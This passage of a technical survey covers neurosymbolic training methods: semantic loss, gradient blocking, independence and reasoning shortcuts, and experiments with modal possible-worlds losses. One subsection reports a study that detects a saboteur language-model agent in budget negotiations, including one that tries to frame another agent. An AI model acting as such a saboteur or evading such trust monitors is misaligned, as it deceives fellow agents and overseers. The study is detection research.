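| 8 | 18.9 | 72.7 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 67.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

These are large gains, but the rules in this task nearly determine the answers. On CIFAR-100, where the rules only assign each class to a broad group, the threshold version reached 45.6% accuracy with ten labels per class, against 45.2% without rules. Accuracy dropped when the threshold was too low.

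Reweighting does not settle whether the car should change its action or its perception. Swapping the outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 does not change the loss, so both cases get the same weight, and training still mainly teaches the unsure network not to detect red.

Clark's completion, a method from logic programming, is another way to discourage a model from satisfying a rule by denying its condition. It turns "if" into "if and only if", but He and colleagues found that it did not help when some rules were missing. It would also change the meaning of a prohibition, since "the car stays put if and only if the light is red" obliges the car to move at every green light.

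### Keeping the gradient away from perception

A more direct remedy is to treat the condition as a constant when computing the gradient. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that learn to read the screen in two grid games. One rule is that if the player moves right and stays in the same cell, the cell to the right is a wall. If the gradient also flowed through the condition, the network could satisfy the rule by finding no player anywhere.

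The training labels described whole games, such as whether the player ever reached the goal, not individual cells. The network still learned to recognise the objects almost perfectly, in one game from only 50 recorded episodes. Without the block, recognition was poor. These games are favourable cases because the designers know all the rules and every object is visible.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with van Krieken's finding that removing the gradient on the condition is harmful. The Gödel implication pushes the conclusion at full strength however weak the condition is, whereas the Reichenbach implication with that gradient blocked pushes it in proportion to the condition's truth value. In the games, other parts of the loss also help the network locate the player.

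The main remedies have different effects when the car's outputs for an image of a red light are 0.6 for "red" and 0.9 for "move". The table shows how strongly each remedy pushes down each logit.

| Training | Pull on "red" | Pull on "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Semantic loss, gradient on "red" blocked | 0 | 0.12 |
| Semantic loss and a label for the light | 0.07 | 0.12 |
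| Rule guarded by a label for the light | 0 | 0.90 |

Blocking the gradient to "red" stops the loss from changing that score directly, but the gradient to "move" remains weak. If both outputs come from the same network, training "move" can still change "red" through shared weights.

A label for the light pulls "red" up by 1 − r, here 0.40, which does not quite offset the rule's pull of 0.47. With a penalty weight of β, the label prevails only if

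rm < 1/(1 + β).

The limit is 0.5 for β = 1 and 0.09 for β = 10, so a heavy penalty can temporarily override a correct label. Training on this single image still reaches the right result eventually, because both losses are zero only when "red" is 1 and "move" is 0. A designer can avoid the conflict by training the perception network on labelled lights first and then freezing it. But the rule can then no longer correct the network's perception. If a red light scores only 0.05 and "move" is at 0.9, the rule pulls "move" down by only 0.005.

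When the guard uses labelled lights, the loss at a red light is −log(1 − m), and its derivative with respect to the logit of m is m. This gives by far the strongest gradient on the action, but unlabelled images contribute nothing.

### When the action is the condition

The rule "say 'clear' only if the way is clear" can be written as say → clear, with the action as the condition and the perception as the conclusion. Suppose a parked van blocks the view, and the system outputs 0.9 for "say" and 0.6 for "clear". Semantic loss lowers the logit of "say" by 0.06 and raises that of "clear" by 0.34, so training mainly increases the probability the system assigns to the road behind the van being empty.

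Blocking the gradient on the condition would make this worse, because training could then only raise "clear". The rule's author wants the backward inference here, from "not clear" to "do not say it". Rewriting the rule as "if the way is not clear, do not say 'clear'" doesn't change the semantic loss, but with the condition blocked, training can now only lower "say". Designers who block gradients therefore have to decide for each rule which output is the action, whichever side of the arrow it is on.

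Rules that connect two perceptions need no block. If cross traffic always stops when the car's own light is green, then moving cross traffic is good evidence that the light is not green, even when glare hides the light. Blocking every condition would prevent this inference.

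## Whether a network can satisfy a rule and stay uncertain

A system that may say only what it knows must be able to represent uncertainty. Semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, can prevent this because it usually treats the network's outputs as independent given the input.

Suppose a pedestrian walks behind two parked vans and doesn't come out. The camera can't show which van hides the pedestrian, so the right belief is one half for each van, plus certainty that it is exactly one of them. Let a and b be the network's outputs for "behind the left van" and "behind the right van". If they are independent, the rule "exactly one is true" fails with probability

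ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both terms are 0. The first term is 0 only if one output is 0, and the second only if one output is 1. The rule therefore holds with certainty only when the outputs are (1, 0) or (0, 1). When both outputs are 0.5, the rule holds with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

The gradient is zero at that point, as it was for the car's three actions at one third each, but even a slight imbalance grows during training. If the outputs start at a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, training on the rule pushes them apart until the network is certain that the pedestrian is behind the left van. The system would then count as knowing that the way past the right van is clear.

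### Three results about independent outputs

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this happens with almost every constraint. Their main example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. With outputs r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg, which is 1 only if r or g is 0. The network has to become certain that one particular light is off, although neither the rule nor the image may show which.

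The general proof uses implicants. An implicant fixes some variables so that the constraint holds whatever values the others take, as "red is off" does here. Independent outputs satisfy a constraint with certainty exactly when the outputs that equal 0 or 1 form an implicant. Every assignment that agrees with those fixed outputs has positive probability, because its probability is a product of positive factors. If one such assignment broke the constraint, the constraint would fail with positive probability, so all of them must satisfy it. For "exactly one", every implicant fixes both variables, so independent outputs can satisfy the constraint with certainty only if both equal 0 or 1.

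The second result is that the loss is convex over independent outputs only if the constraint merely fixes some variables and leaves the rest free, as "do not move" does. On a convex loss, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If a constraint has two different minimal implicants, one can take a minimum belonging to each and go halfway between them. Some outputs are then no longer 0 or 1, and those that still are do not guarantee the rule. For the traffic light, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, but the midpoint has a loss of 0.29. If the network gives a probability to each complete assignment instead, the loss is convex in those probabilities, because the rule's probability is just the sum of some of them. (All this concerns the outputs, not the network's weights.)

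Third, the minima are often disconnected. Each implicant gives a connected block of minima, in which the free outputs range from 0 to 1, and two blocks touch only where they share a satisfying assignment. The traffic light's two blocks meet at "both off", but the minima of "exactly one" are two isolated points. Any path between those points crosses a point where a = b, and there the rule holds with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most 0.5. If a network has converged on the wrong van, its loss must therefore rise to at least 0.69 before it can reach the right one.

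Dropping the independence assumption is not enough to keep a network uncertain. When van Krieken and colleagues minimised the loss for the traffic light directly, without images, the independent outputs gave one light a probability of zero, as predicted. A softmax over all four assignments, which can represent any probability distribution over them, reached a wider range of solutions but still moved towards certainty.

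One could also leave the outputs at 0.5 and condition them on the rule afterwards, which gives the right belief about the two vans. Van Krieken and colleagues object that minimising semantic loss moves the outputs away from 0.5 anyway. Their objection is weaker for the semantic probabilistic layer, which also conditions on the rule during training.

### The reply: missing negative examples

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the overconfidence to a truncated loss. Their loss is −log P for an example that satisfies the constraint and −log(1 − P) for an example that violates it, where P is the probability that the constraint holds. The 2024 analysis used only the first term.

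They tested this with handwritten digits that represented lights, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The training labels indicated only whether at most one light in a pair was on.

| Network | Training examples | Result on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent outputs | satisfying and violating | recognises all four combinations |
| Two independent outputs | satisfying only | always answers "both off", even when both are on |
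| One softmax over the four combinations | satisfying and violating | recognises "both on", but favours one answer for the other three combinations |

The softmax network shows a winner-take-all effect, which Zsolt Zombori and colleagues had proved for a single linear layer followed by a softmax. For an acceptable answer with probability p, the loss pushes the logit up by p(1/S − 1), where S is the total probability of all acceptable answers. If the only two acceptable answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, their logits are pushed up by 0.3 and 0.2, so the answer that starts ahead, perhaps by chance, gets further ahead at every step.

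The experiment shows that independent outputs can learn better than a softmax over combinations. It does not contradict the theorems, because every digit is visible and the task does not require uncertainty. Much of the learning also comes from the negative examples, since a pair labelled as a violation must consist of two 1s and the network can learn from it what a 1 looks like.

Rules of conduct rarely come with examples labelled as cases where the rule should fail. A designer who penalises moving on red, for instance, applies the penalty to every image. The original semantic loss formula by Xu and colleagues has no term for violations either, so "truncated" is an odd name for it. Faronius and Dos Martires make the stronger point that designers normally add semantic loss to a supervised loss, whose labels can counteract the bias. But this protects only the outputs that have labels, and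 only partly.

### A task that the labels cannot settle

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the digit experiment was too easy, because only one reading of the digits fits its labels. They changed the label to whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them had swapped the digits.

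A network that predicts two binary digits independently can't be certain that they differ while staying unsure which one is 1. Giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1 gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the digits are as likely to match as to differ. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs can express uncertainty between different readings only when some variables are fixed and the others are entirely free, which is rare in practice.

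They also tested two losses on networks that can represent dependence. The "even" loss trains the network to give equal probability to all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Every network in the table predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly. The other figures are also percentages.

| Network and loss | Lights: digits correct | Lights: calibration error | Differ or not: digits correct | Differ or not: calibration error |
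|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Softmax over combinations, semantic loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Softmax over combinations, even loss | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, semantic loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other, even loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

On the second task, nothing in the data favours the correct reading, so the best a network can do is be uncertain. The network that predicts one digit after the other can represent this uncertainty, but with semantic loss it was as overconfident as the independent network. The even loss made it far less overconfident. But on the lights task, the same loss added uncertainty where the data already determined the answer, and lowered accuracy by 11 points.

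By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call independence a modelling choice and accept the negative results for models that assume it. A program can start from independent random choices and still make its concepts depend on one another. In the van example, the network needs only one output, for "left", if the program defines "right" as its opposite. The rule then always holds, and the output can stay at 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues had already granted this, but they note that benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack such additions. A designer also has to see the dependence in advance, which is harder when there are hundreds of rules.

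### Diffusion models over concepts

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, keep independence within each step of a longer process:

1. Hide all the concepts.
2. Predict every hidden concept independently, given the image and the concepts revealed so far.
3. Draw a value for one concept from its predicted probability, reveal it, and return to step 2.

In the van example, the network can first predict 0.5 for each van. If the draw puts the pedestrian behind the left van, the network then predicts 0 for the right van. Otherwise, it predicts 1. Every sample then satisfies the rule, with the pedestrian behind the left van in half of the samples and behind the right van in the other half.

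The true concepts have no labels, so training draws candidate concepts that fit the known answer and hides some of their values. The first term in the loss trains the network to restore those values, the second rewards predictions that lead to the right answer, and the third rewards variety among the candidates. The weights of the three terms were critical to the results.

The next table compares this method with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and BEARS, an ensemble of independent networks trained to differ from one another. The tasks come from RSBench, a collection of problems whose labels don't determine the concepts. Two are versions of digit addition. In the third, BDD-OIA, the model predicts from a dashcam image which actions a car may take. All figures are percentages.

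| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | BEARS | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half: concepts correct | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 70.6 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST Even-Odd: concepts correct | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| MNIST Even-Odd: calibration error | 81.0 | 82.2 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| Driving: concept F1 | 10.4 | – | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Driving: calibration error | 38.9 | – | 16.0 | 18.9 |

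The diffusion model is much better calibrated on the digits, but the ensemble is slightly better on both measures on real driving images. A model can also represent an ambiguity without resolving it. On unfamiliar digit combinations in the Even-Odd task, the diffusion model got only 0.02% of the sums right.

Its stronger advantage is scale. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, it found the shortest path 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method tested. It still needs either a compact circuit for the rule or an answer that splits into separate parts. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) makes a smaller change to the ensemble idea, using one network with several sets of outputs and rewarding them for differing from their average.

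### Reasoning shortcuts

A network has learned a reasoning shortcut if it satisfies the rules and predicts the right labels, but its concepts mean the wrong things. Takemura and Inoue distinguish these shortcuts from cases where a network satisfies a constraint without doing the task, for example by predicting that the rule's condition is false.

Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and the only training labels are "stop" and "go". The network may then swap the two concepts. Suppose the same network is later used in an ambulance on an emergency call, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

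| Scene | Concept after the swap | Car | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, no red light | red light | stop | stop | go |
| red light, no pedestrian | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |
| neither | neither | go | go | go |

The car behaves correctly in all four scenes, so more "stop" and "go" labels will not reveal the swap. With the same swap, however, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

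Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, in their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give two conditions that together allow shortcuts. The rules must allow the same label to follow from different combinations of concepts, and the network must be flexible enough to learn a wrong combination. If a car may go only when it sees a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, "go" is consistent with one of the eight combinations of these concepts and "stop" with the other seven. An unrestricted network can then predict every label correctly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the concepts, even with unlimited data.

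Restricting the network can remove the problem. Suppose one network reads each digit separately. If the label is the sum of two digits, swapping 0 and 1 would produce errors, because two 0s sum to 0 and two 1s sum to 2. If the label states only whether the digits differ, both pairs have the same label and the swap produces no errors. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such cases to symmetries in the constraints. Checking only for swaps can miss other changes that a rule allows. For example, if the label is the difference between two digits modulo 10, a network can read every digit as the next one up and still get the labels right.

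*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists several kinds of remedy:

- Labels for the concepts are the most direct remedy, but can be expensive.
- Extra rules or a second task can break the symmetry. Training on the ambulance's decisions as well would expose the swap above.
- The network can also learn to reconstruct its input from the concepts, or to keep its concept predictions spread out.
- If the ambiguity remains, an ensemble or a diffusion model can at least represent it.

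A few labels may help a lot. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares inputs with prototypes of each concept and uses one labelled example per concept. This raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the Even-Odd task and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, another benchmark. The measure differs from the one in the diffusion experiments, but the gain suggests that, where labels can settle a concept, a designer should get a few before trying to improve the network's uncertainty.

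Labels do not show what is behind a parked van. Van Krieken and colleagues identify a partly blocked view as a case where independent outputs may be unable to represent even the correct distribution.

### Confidence in place of knowledge

For the rule "say the way is clear only if you know it is", a designer without a knowledge operator might use the network's confidence c that the way is clear to represent knowledge. Training can then lower the penalty by raising c, and labels do not fully prevent this.

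Suppose the system always says "clear", and the road behind a parked van is in fact clear in nine out of ten images. With labels alone, cross-entropy is lowest at c = 0.9. The semantic loss for the rule is −log c, because the system always speaks. With weight β, the average total loss is

−(0.9 + β) log c − 0.1 log(1 − c),

and its minimum is at c = (0.9 + β)/(1 + β).

| β | Confidence that the way is clear | Share of images with a pedestrian |
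|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.999 | 10% |

If the system needs a confidence c of 0.99 to speak, a large enough penalty weight raises c to that threshold, even though the system has learned nothing about the road. In practice the rule also discourages speaking, but as long as the task rewards speaking, the penalty still partly raises c. If "clear" has no labels, setting it to true whenever the system speaks is a reasoning shortcut.

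A better stand-in first needs a confidence value, c, that training on the rule cannot change. The designer can block the rule's gradient to c and train c only on labels, which keeps c at 0.9 in this example.

The network's scores must also match the frequencies within each kind of view, because calibration averaged over all images is too weak a requirement. Suppose half the images show an open road that is always clear, and half show a van with a pedestrian behind it one time in ten. A network that assigns a 0.95 probability of a clear road to every image is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't distinguish open views from blocked ones.

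When several facts depend on each other, the system also needs a joint probability distribution over them. With a diffusion model, it could draw ten samples and report the way past the left van as clear only if no sample puts the pedestrian there. If the pedestrian is equally likely to be at either van, all ten samples miss the left van about once in a thousand times. But if the pedestrian is there in only 1% of cases, all ten miss it about 90% of the time, so sampling protects well only against common possibilities.

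Finally, the system must be able to answer "cannot tell", and the penalty for an answer must depend on what is on the road, not on the system's confidence. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false "clear", 0 for a true one and 0.01 for "cannot tell". Answering "clear" then has a lower expected penalty than "cannot tell" only if the chance of a pedestrian is below 1%, and raising c does not reduce the penalty for a false "clear". The small penalty for "cannot tell" keeps the system from giving that answer every time.

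This still rewards reliability, which is weaker than knowledge in the Kripke sense. To teach the stricter condition, a designer could collect views that look the same but differ in what was behind the van, and label all of them "cannot tell", including those where the road was empty. These labels would serve the same purpose as the "I do not know" reports from Sulc's warehouse robots.

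## What possible-worlds losses have achieved in experiments

Almost all the experimental evidence on modal losses comes from Antonin Sulc of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in one case with Noor Naddour. In the 2026 tutorial, Sulc calls the studies illustrations, not benchmarks, and reports that a simpler method does as well or nearly as well on every task. Sulc claims modal losses have an advantage because people can inspect the learned accessibility relation and use it to answer new questions. To see what □ and ◇ contribute, we have to compare each modal model with one that has the same information but no modal operators.

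### A traffic norm learned from compliant drivers

The main test of obligation and permission is a simulated pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. Each of the 384 worlds is one car's situation, defined by its position, the colour of the light, whether there is an emergency vehicle, the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and the type of vehicle. The car can stay or advance one position, and the model has to learn which moves are permissible.

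It learns from 300 simulated drivers who obey a norm that is not given to the model. They enter the crosswalk only on green, with no emergency vehicle and no pedestrian closer than 3 metres, and they never stop on it. Pedestrians in the training data cross only on red, so no driver faces a green light with a pedestrian nearby. In total, about 81 of the 216 worlds used in training never occur in the demonstrations. One written rule, "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it", covers part of this gap. The rule is correct but doesn't cover a pedestrian standing 1 or 2 metres away.

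Sulc compared four models on 2,000 new drivers per run, half of whom broke the norm:

- The lookup permits exactly the moves that the training drivers made.
- The data-only model is a network trained on those moves.
- The filter is the same network, with moves that break the written rule removed after training.
- The modal model also trains on the written rule and on seriality (◇⊤), the requirement that some move always be permissible.

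In the table, a dead end is a world with no permissible move, and "waits" are compliant waits where the written rule forbids entering.

| Model | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Waits flagged | Compliant drivers flagged | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 81 |
| Data only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% | 0 |
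| Filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% | 3 |
| Modal | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% | 0 |

The lookup catches every violation because it forbids everything unfamiliar, including much of what compliant drivers do. The data-only network never flags a car that drives at a pedestrian on a green light. The filter corrects that but creates three situations in which no action appears permitted, presumably the same situation for a car, a van and a truck. The light is green and a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. Entering breaks the rule, and waiting looks forbidden because no driver in the training data ever waited at a green light without an emergency vehicle present. The modal model learns that waiting must be permissible because nothing else is, which probably explains much of the drop in false alarms from 38% to 20%.

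This improves on the filter, although not on violations of the written rule itself. The modal model enforces that rule with a mask that sets the permission for any move onto an occupied crosswalk to zero. Sulc added the mask because, with seriality only in the loss, the forbidden move became permissible again in three of five runs. The 100% in the first column is therefore guaranteed by construction, as it is for the filter.

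The rule's □ loss acts on the permissions before the mask is applied, so the network itself learns to lower the permission to drive onto an occupied crosswalk. This carries over to nearby situations that the rule doesn't cover. With a pedestrian 1 metre away, the permission to enter falls to about 0.5, and the modal model flags 29% of the violations at 1–2 metres, while the filter flags none. Seriality accounts for the permission to wait. But with only two possible moves, the □ loss is little more than a penalty on permitting the forbidden one, and ◇⊤ is a smooth maximum of two permissions. A designer could add both terms to an ordinary classifier without reference to possible worlds.

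The 29% figure is unstable, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points over five runs. No model learned that a driver may wait at green when the pedestrian is farther away. The hidden norm permits this, but no driver does it, and neither the rule nor seriality implies it.

The traffic model evaluates drivers but doesn't control a car, whereas Sulc's work on continuous situations includes a test in which □ shapes behaviour. A particle drifts outwards in a simulated vessel, and a network learns to apply an extra force to it. The network is trained only to make "always safe" true on random paths. With this force, the share of paths that leave the vessel fell from 61.7% to 0%. A fixed inward push near the wall, which Sulc calls a trivial baseline, reduced it to 24.2%. A network trained on a plain penalty for leaving the vessel would have been a more informative comparison.

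A second continuous test used both operators on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system whose path switches between two lobes. The formula required every path to stay bounded and some path to visit the second lobe. Adding it lowered the long-range prediction error from 132 to 111 in a model without random noise, but raised it from 69 to 80 in a model with noise. Even so, Sulc's plots show the noisy model reaching both lobes with the formula but not without it.

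### What each robot can see

The warehouse study has four robots and 70 possible placements of the boxes on eight shelves. Each robot's camera covers some of the shelves, and the model isn't told which ones. For 28 of the placements, the model receives every robot's report on every shelf: "I know it is occupied", "I know it is empty" or "I do not know". It receives no labels for which placements a robot can tell apart.

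Both kinds of report are needed because an empty relation satisfies every "I know" report and a full relation satisfies every "I do not know" report.

Sulc tried two ways of representing the relation. The dense form has a separate number for each pair of placements. The other form has one non-negative weight per robot and shelf, and computes

A[s, s′] = σ(β − Σ wₖ),

where the sum runs over the shelves k on which the placements s and s′ differ. A large weight means that the robot notices a difference on that shelf.

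With weights per shelf, training recovered all four camera views exactly in all five runs, and the model reproduced every report for the 42 placements it had not seen. The dense form failed on those placements. For robot 2, it recovered the correct row of the relation for 25 of the 28 reported placements and for none of the other 42. No report constrained the rows for those 42 placements, so they kept their starting value of 0.02, which made the robot appear to know everything there.

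The weighted form works because it assumes that a robot either sees a shelf or doesn't, which is how Sulc generated the data. Its success also depends on the starting weights. When these were lower, 20% to 30% of runs ended with a wrong camera view. The loss in those runs was two to five times as high, so a designer could have spotted them.

A logistic regression for each robot and shelf reproduced 99% of the unseen reports, so predicting reports doesn't require modal logic. The modal model did better on questions that never appeared in training, such as "does robot 2 know that shelf 1 or shelf 2 is occupied?" and "does robot 1 know that robot 2 knows about shelf 3?". It made no errors on any of the four kinds of question Sulc tested. A classifier of single-shelf reports, with rules for combining its answers, scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Although this gap is small, a better classifier would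 not close it, because a robot can know that one of two shelves is occupied without knowing which.

The results here support using possible worlds, but give weaker support for gradient descent. Sulc also built a Kripke model by hand, assuming that a robot sees exactly the shelves it claimed to know about in every reported placement, and that model also reproduced the reports perfectly.

### Axioms measured after training and axioms imposed during it

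In the same study, inspection can reveal how the faulty camera leads to false reports. Robot 3 sees shelves 5 to 8, but its camera always shows shelf 7 as occupied. It therefore makes a false report about shelf 7 in each of the 35 placements where that shelf is empty. In four of these, shelves 5, 6 and 8 are full, so the robot counts four boxes and concludes that shelves 1 to 4 are empty, although one of them holds the fourth box. This adds four false reports, for a total of 39.

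Sulc scores axiom T, which requires every world to be accessible from itself, by averaging A[w, w] over all worlds. After the dense form was trained on all 70 placements with no axiom imposed, the three working robots scored 0.96 to 0.98. Robot 3's true relation excludes the actual placement in half the cases, so its "knowledge" is only belief. Its score was correctly low, at 0.48 compared with 0.50 for the true relation.

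A designer who assumes that the robots have knowledge might impose T during training. What happens then depends on how.

| Axioms imposed on robot 3 | T score | Its own reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | fit of 0.96 |
| T, exactly | 1 | all 39 false reports remain violated |
| All axioms of S5, as soft penalties | 0.98 | fit of 0.91 |
| 4 and 5 only, as soft penalties | 0.49 | no violations |

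Imposing T exactly still exposes the fault, because the 39 false reports cannot be satisfied. Imposing it softly makes the relation look like that of a working camera, and the only remaining sign of the fault is a slightly worse fit. Soft T penalties could likewise make false beliefs pass for knowledge if the system that reports on the road had a stuck camera. Sulc advises imposing only what is known to hold.

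Imposed axioms can also improve accuracy when data is scarce. With reports from only 10% of the placements, adding the S5 penalties raised the dense form's accuracy on unseen placements from 0.21 to 0.91. The penalties copy what the model has learned about one placement to others that the robot cannot tell apart from it. The axioms help more when a designer has less data, but it is then also harder to check whether they are true.

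A good score on an axiom that nobody imposed can also be uninformative. Sulc and Naddour found a perfect score on axiom T for agents judging each other's honesty, but only because they had fixed every agent's trust in itself at 1. A relation between engine states was symmetric because its formula made it so. None of the four relations they checked was more transitive than its general shape would explain. The clearest findings were that the trust relation and a relation between sentences of a story were less symmetric than comparable random relations.

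### What Anne thinks Bob thinks

Sulc trained a network to work out from stories who saw which event. For example, if Bob leaves the room before Anne moves the ball from the box to the basket, Bob still thinks it is in the box, and Anne knows that he does. A world is a set of events that may have happened, and each person has access only to the world containing the events they saw. The network learned from the answers to simple questions such as "where does Bob think the ball is?". At test time, "where does Anne think Bob thinks the ball is?" translates into a formula with two nested □ operators, and the hardest questions require four.

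On generated stories, the model correctly answered 95% of the simple questions and 79% of the fourfold ones. The same network scored 68% and 38% when it answered directly, without the nested operators. The language model gpt-oss 120B, given the rule for who believes what, scored 95% and 66%.

This is the best result for nesting operators over learned worlds, but it gives less support to the smooth □ as a training signal. In these stories, the nested formula has a simple exact answer: the ball is wherever the last event that everyone in the chain saw left it. When Sulc trained the same network on this exact rule, it reached 100% at every level, so most of the errors came from the smooth operator. The usual modal loss, which is 1 − U for a statement asserted to be true, failed in all five runs. The network learned to predict that everyone saw everything, even though the loss was lower for the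 correct solution. Sulc had to use the midpoint of the two truth bounds instead.

Sulc acknowledges that a program told who was in the room solves the task perfectly, and that a parser could extract this information from such regular stories. The test also leaves out lies and private messages, where people's beliefs depend on whom they trust.

A test of belief in continuous situations was less successful. One of five simulated rovers has a broken sensor and wrongly believes that a chasm is somewhere else. An alarm should sound when this rover's score for "I believe every path is safe" exceeds 0.8 and the other rovers' score for "a collision is possible" exceeds 0.3. The first score stayed above 0.8 throughout training, when each estimate used 24 random paths. In the final evaluation, which used 256 paths and was more precise, it was 0.73, so the alarm would not have sounded.

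### The same tasks without the operators

Sulc and Naddour's paper contains the most direct comparisons between modal losses and plain ones. One test is to colour the nodes of a graph with three colours so that no two connected nodes match. The accessibility relation is the graph itself, and each colour has a rule of the form "if this node is red, no neighbour is red", or red → ¬◇red. The plain penalty adds up the probabilities that neighbours share a colour. The relational network passes messages between neighbouring nodes. The table shows how many of ten graphs each method solved at each size.

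| Method | 12 nodes | 20 nodes | 30 nodes | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal loss | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Relational network | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Semantic loss | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |
| Plain penalty | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |

The modal loss solved 11 more graphs than the plain penalty, but eight of those were among the smallest. The plain penalty solved nine graphs with 20 nodes and only two with 12, so its settings may have been unsuitable for the small ones. On larger graphs, the ordinary modal loss did about as well as the plain penalty, and a version that concentrates on the worst conflicts collapsed beyond 50 nodes. Adding a small plain penalty to that version let it solve every graph up to 150 nodes. Since the relational network tied with the modal loss, Sulc and Naddour credit the relational structure, not the modal operator. Conventional solvers coloured all 30 graphs.

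In the second test, the model estimates from sensor readings whether a jet engine will fail within 30 cycles. Two states are accessible from each other if their readings are similar. Training imposes □safe on engines with more than 100 cycles left and ◇fail-soon on those close to failure. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a failing state above a safe one. The modal model scored 0.980, below both logistic regression on the raw sensors (0.988) and its own classifier without the modal layer (0.990).

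Sulc and Naddour emphasise that the bounds form a readable safety margin. On average, □safe falls from 0.93 for healthy engines to 0.66 for those in between and 0.08 for those near failure, although the loss has no term for the middle group. But ◇fail-soon, which averages 0.07, 0.34 and 0.93 for the same groups, adds no further information. Each pair sums to 1, allowing for rounding, because "safe" is defined as "not fail-soon" and □ and ◇ are dual. Sulc and Naddour call this the deontic test, but it predicts what an engine will do and contains no rule that could be obeyed or disobeyed.

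The third test is to find a saboteur among six language-model agents negotiating a budget. A separate model scores each message for whether it supports or contradicts the claim that the budget is fair, and these scores give each agent j a coherence cⱼ. Training then fits a trust matrix, where A[i, j] is how much agent i trusts agent j, and the agent with the least incoming trust is the suspect. This method found the saboteur in 12 of 15 negotiations where the saboteur drifted politely, compared with 3 of 15 for a language model that judged the whole transcript. When the saboteur also tried to frame another agent, the trust matrix identified it in 15 negotiations and the language model in 5. With the largest underlying model tested (14 billion parameters), both methods found the saboteur every time.

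The advantage comes from the message scores, not the modal loss. For agent i, □coherent is fully true only if 1 − A[i, j] + cⱼ is at least 1 for every j, so A[i, j] must be at most cⱼ. A plain penalty of max(0, A[i, j] − cⱼ) is zero under the same condition. Sulc and Naddour prove this equivalence and conclude that the two losses detect saboteurs equally well. With a better scorer and the same logic, the method found the polite saboteur in all 15 negotiations.

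Their fourth test, putting five scrambled sentences in order, is the most favourable to a modal formula. The modal model checks whether each sentence can follow the one before it until the story ends. A larger network trained to compare sentences in pairs ordered pairs equally well, with 76.3% accuracy. But the modal model put 23.6% of whole stories in the right order, compared with 13.9% for the pairwise network. The comparison comes from a single run.

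### Merging only what the reviewers know to be correct

Sulc's code-review study comes closest to the rule "say 'clear' only if you know it is". A system may merge a code change only if it knows that the change is correct. The worlds are seven hypotheses about the change, "correct" and six types of bug. In training, the system learns which reports each of 17 reviewers can give under each hypothesis. Every report rules out some hypotheses. The system merges the change if only "correct" is left, rejects it if only bugs are left, and otherwise asks a more expensive reviewer.

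On new code, the modal method made the right decision 86.7% of the time. The simplest method, merging whenever the free automated tests passed, was cheaper and was right 93.6% of the time. Logistic regression on all the reports was right 98.5% of the time.

All the modal system's mistakes came from training, which rounds the relation to yes or no. A false alarm that a reviewer raises on 9% of correct changes then counts as impossible for a correct change, so one such alarm permanently rules out "correct". The system then "knows", in the Kripke sense, that the change has a bug, because its relation has wrongly excluded the world where the change is correct. Sulc suggests keeping the relation graded where accuracy matters most, or using it only to decide whom to ask next.

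### Inspectability and replication

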